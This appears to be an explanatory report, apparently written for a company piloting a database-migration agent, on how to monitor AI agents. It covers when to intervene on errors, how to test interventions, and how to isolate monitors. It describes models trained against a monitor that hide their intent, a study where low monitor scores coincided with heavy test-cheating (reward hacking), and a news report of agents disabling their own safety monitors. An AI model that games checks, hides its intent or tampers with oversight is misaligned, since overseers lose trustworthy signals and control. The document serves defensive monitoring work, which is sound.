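An alarm can correctly identify an error and still do harm, because agents often correct their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models proposed the labels independently, and three researchers checked them. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without help. Those recoveries took a median of two steps in the desktop tasks and three in the web tasks, although one took 78.

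These figures suggest waiting briefly before interrupting an agent over a minor error. In the desktop tasks, agents recovered from 55% of errors, about half of those within two steps, so an error that remained after two steps had only about a 38% chance of being corrected later. In the migration, waiting two steps takes 40 seconds, which is reasonable if the next two actions are reversible but would be a mistake at step 560. The errors in the study also include slips such as typing into the wrong field, which an agent can notice from the result, whereas an agent that believes it is obeying the billing rule has no similar reason to reconsider.

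Duan and colleagues also tried to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. Their best method missed 25% to 41% of the errors that persisted, depending on the agent. They did not test whether acting on the predictions improved results.

Vasudev and colleagues tested interventions, and their further experiments suggest that an accurate monitor could make results worse mainly because the interruptions themselves do harm. One agent answered 57% of a set of questions correctly without a monitor, 51% with one, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random steps. Even a perfect predictor that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by just four to eight percentage points. More detailed feedback didn't reliably help. For the most sensitive agent, replacing a generic warning with a specific explanation lowered the success rate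 from 37% to 25%.

The company's pilot should therefore include a group of runs with random interruptions, as well as one with the monitor's interventions and one with no interventions. If the monitor's interventions do no better than random ones, improving its accuracy may be wasted effort. A pause that an engineer dismisses should do less harm than an automatic warning, because the pause adds nothing to the agent's context.

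Chance can make an intervention appear to change more outcomes than it does. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, and the company runs each task once with the monitor and once without. Even if the intervention has no effect, about half of the tasks that succeed without the monitor will fail with it, and about half of those that fail without it will succeed with it. The overall success rate stays the same on average, but the company will greatly overestimate both how many runs the monitor rescues and how many it spoils. It is better to save a copy of the agent and the database at each alarm, then continue from that copy several times with the intervention and several times without it.

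### When training has pushed the signal down

A low score is evidence of good conduct only if it is more common in good runs than in bad ones. Suppose one run in ten is bad, and the monitor gives low scores to 90% of good runs and 20% of bad ones. A low score then reduces the chance that a run is bad from 10% to about 2.4%. If developers train the agent to get low scores, it may learn to get them in bad runs too. The models in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) did this by hiding their intent. Once every run gets a low score, the chance that a low-scoring run is bad returns to 10%, so the score provides no information.

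In October 2026, Zhou and Tao showed in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* how little can be inferred from a low monitor score after such training. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on programming problems, rewarding it for passing one visible test and penalising it for a high score from a monitor. The model could cheat by writing code that passed only the visible test, and hidden tests checked for this. Two of the monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its answer, since settling early was a sign of cheating in this setting. Both had passed an offline check, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

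Zhou and Tao trained the model three times with each of these monitors, changing only the random seed. The median score at the end was zero in all six runs, but the model cheated in 9% to 16% of its answers in three runs and in 88% to 94% in the other three. The median did not show this difference, but the hidden tests did, because they checked the model's conduct directly and had not been used in training.

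A third monitor, an activation probe, had an AUROC of 0.78 offline but failed during training because it was read at a different point in the text from where the researchers had validated it. Its score was almost zero from the first recorded step, and the model cheated in over 95% of its answers in all three cases. The company can catch this kind of fault by passing a known bad run through the live system and checking that the score rises.

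The study used only three seeds per monitor, one older model and a form of cheating that was easy to find. It shows that the same low reading can accompany very different conduct, but not how often that happens. The same problem could arise without training, for example if the company kept rewriting the migration agent's prompt until the alarms stopped. In either case, the company should compare the invoices directly, keep that comparison out of training, and repeat the timing test on the changed agent.

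### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

Test results apply only while the monitor runs as it did in the test, so the agent must not be able to alter it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's agents disabled or weakened their monitoring during internal coding work, and that the company could not yet explain why. Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks of testing, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, an outside review published by METR.

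An agent can damage its monitor without meaning to. The migration agent deletes a backup to free disk space, and it could just as easily delete the monitor's logs. The monitor should therefore run on a separate machine, under an account the agent cannot use, and the agent should have no access to the monitor's settings, logs or alarm channel. The monitor should get its record of each step from the software that runs the agent's loop, not from files the agent can edit.

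The software should also treat a missing score as an alarm, because otherwise a monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. The company can check this in a rehearsal by switching the monitor off partway through and confirming that the agent pauses before its next action.
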